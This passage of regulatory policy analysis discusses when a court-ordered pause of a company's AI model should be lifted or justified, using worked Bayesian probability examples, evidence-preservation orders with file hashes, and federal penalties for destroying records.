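The company also needs a quick way to challenge the order. Someone under a restraining order issued without notice can ask the court to lift it after giving the party who obtained it two days' notice, or less if the court agrees. The reviewer should consider what the investigators have learned since the order began. Suppose they paused the model when the allegation was 67% likely to be true, then ran a search that would find evidence 80% of the time if it were true. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about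 29%, which is below the 40% needed for a two-week pause, so the pause should end.

Penalties for destroying evidence make it safer to wait for more evidence before intervening. Under US federal law, a person who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. These penalties deter deletion only if someone can detect it, so a preservation order should require the company to give an outsider a list of the files and their hashes on the first day.

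If protected files then disappear, the regulator can count that as evidence for the allegation. Suppose such files go missing in 20% of cases where the allegation is true and, through carelessness, in 2% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, so missing files would raise the probability that the allegation is true from 17% to 67%, which is enough to justify the two-week pause.
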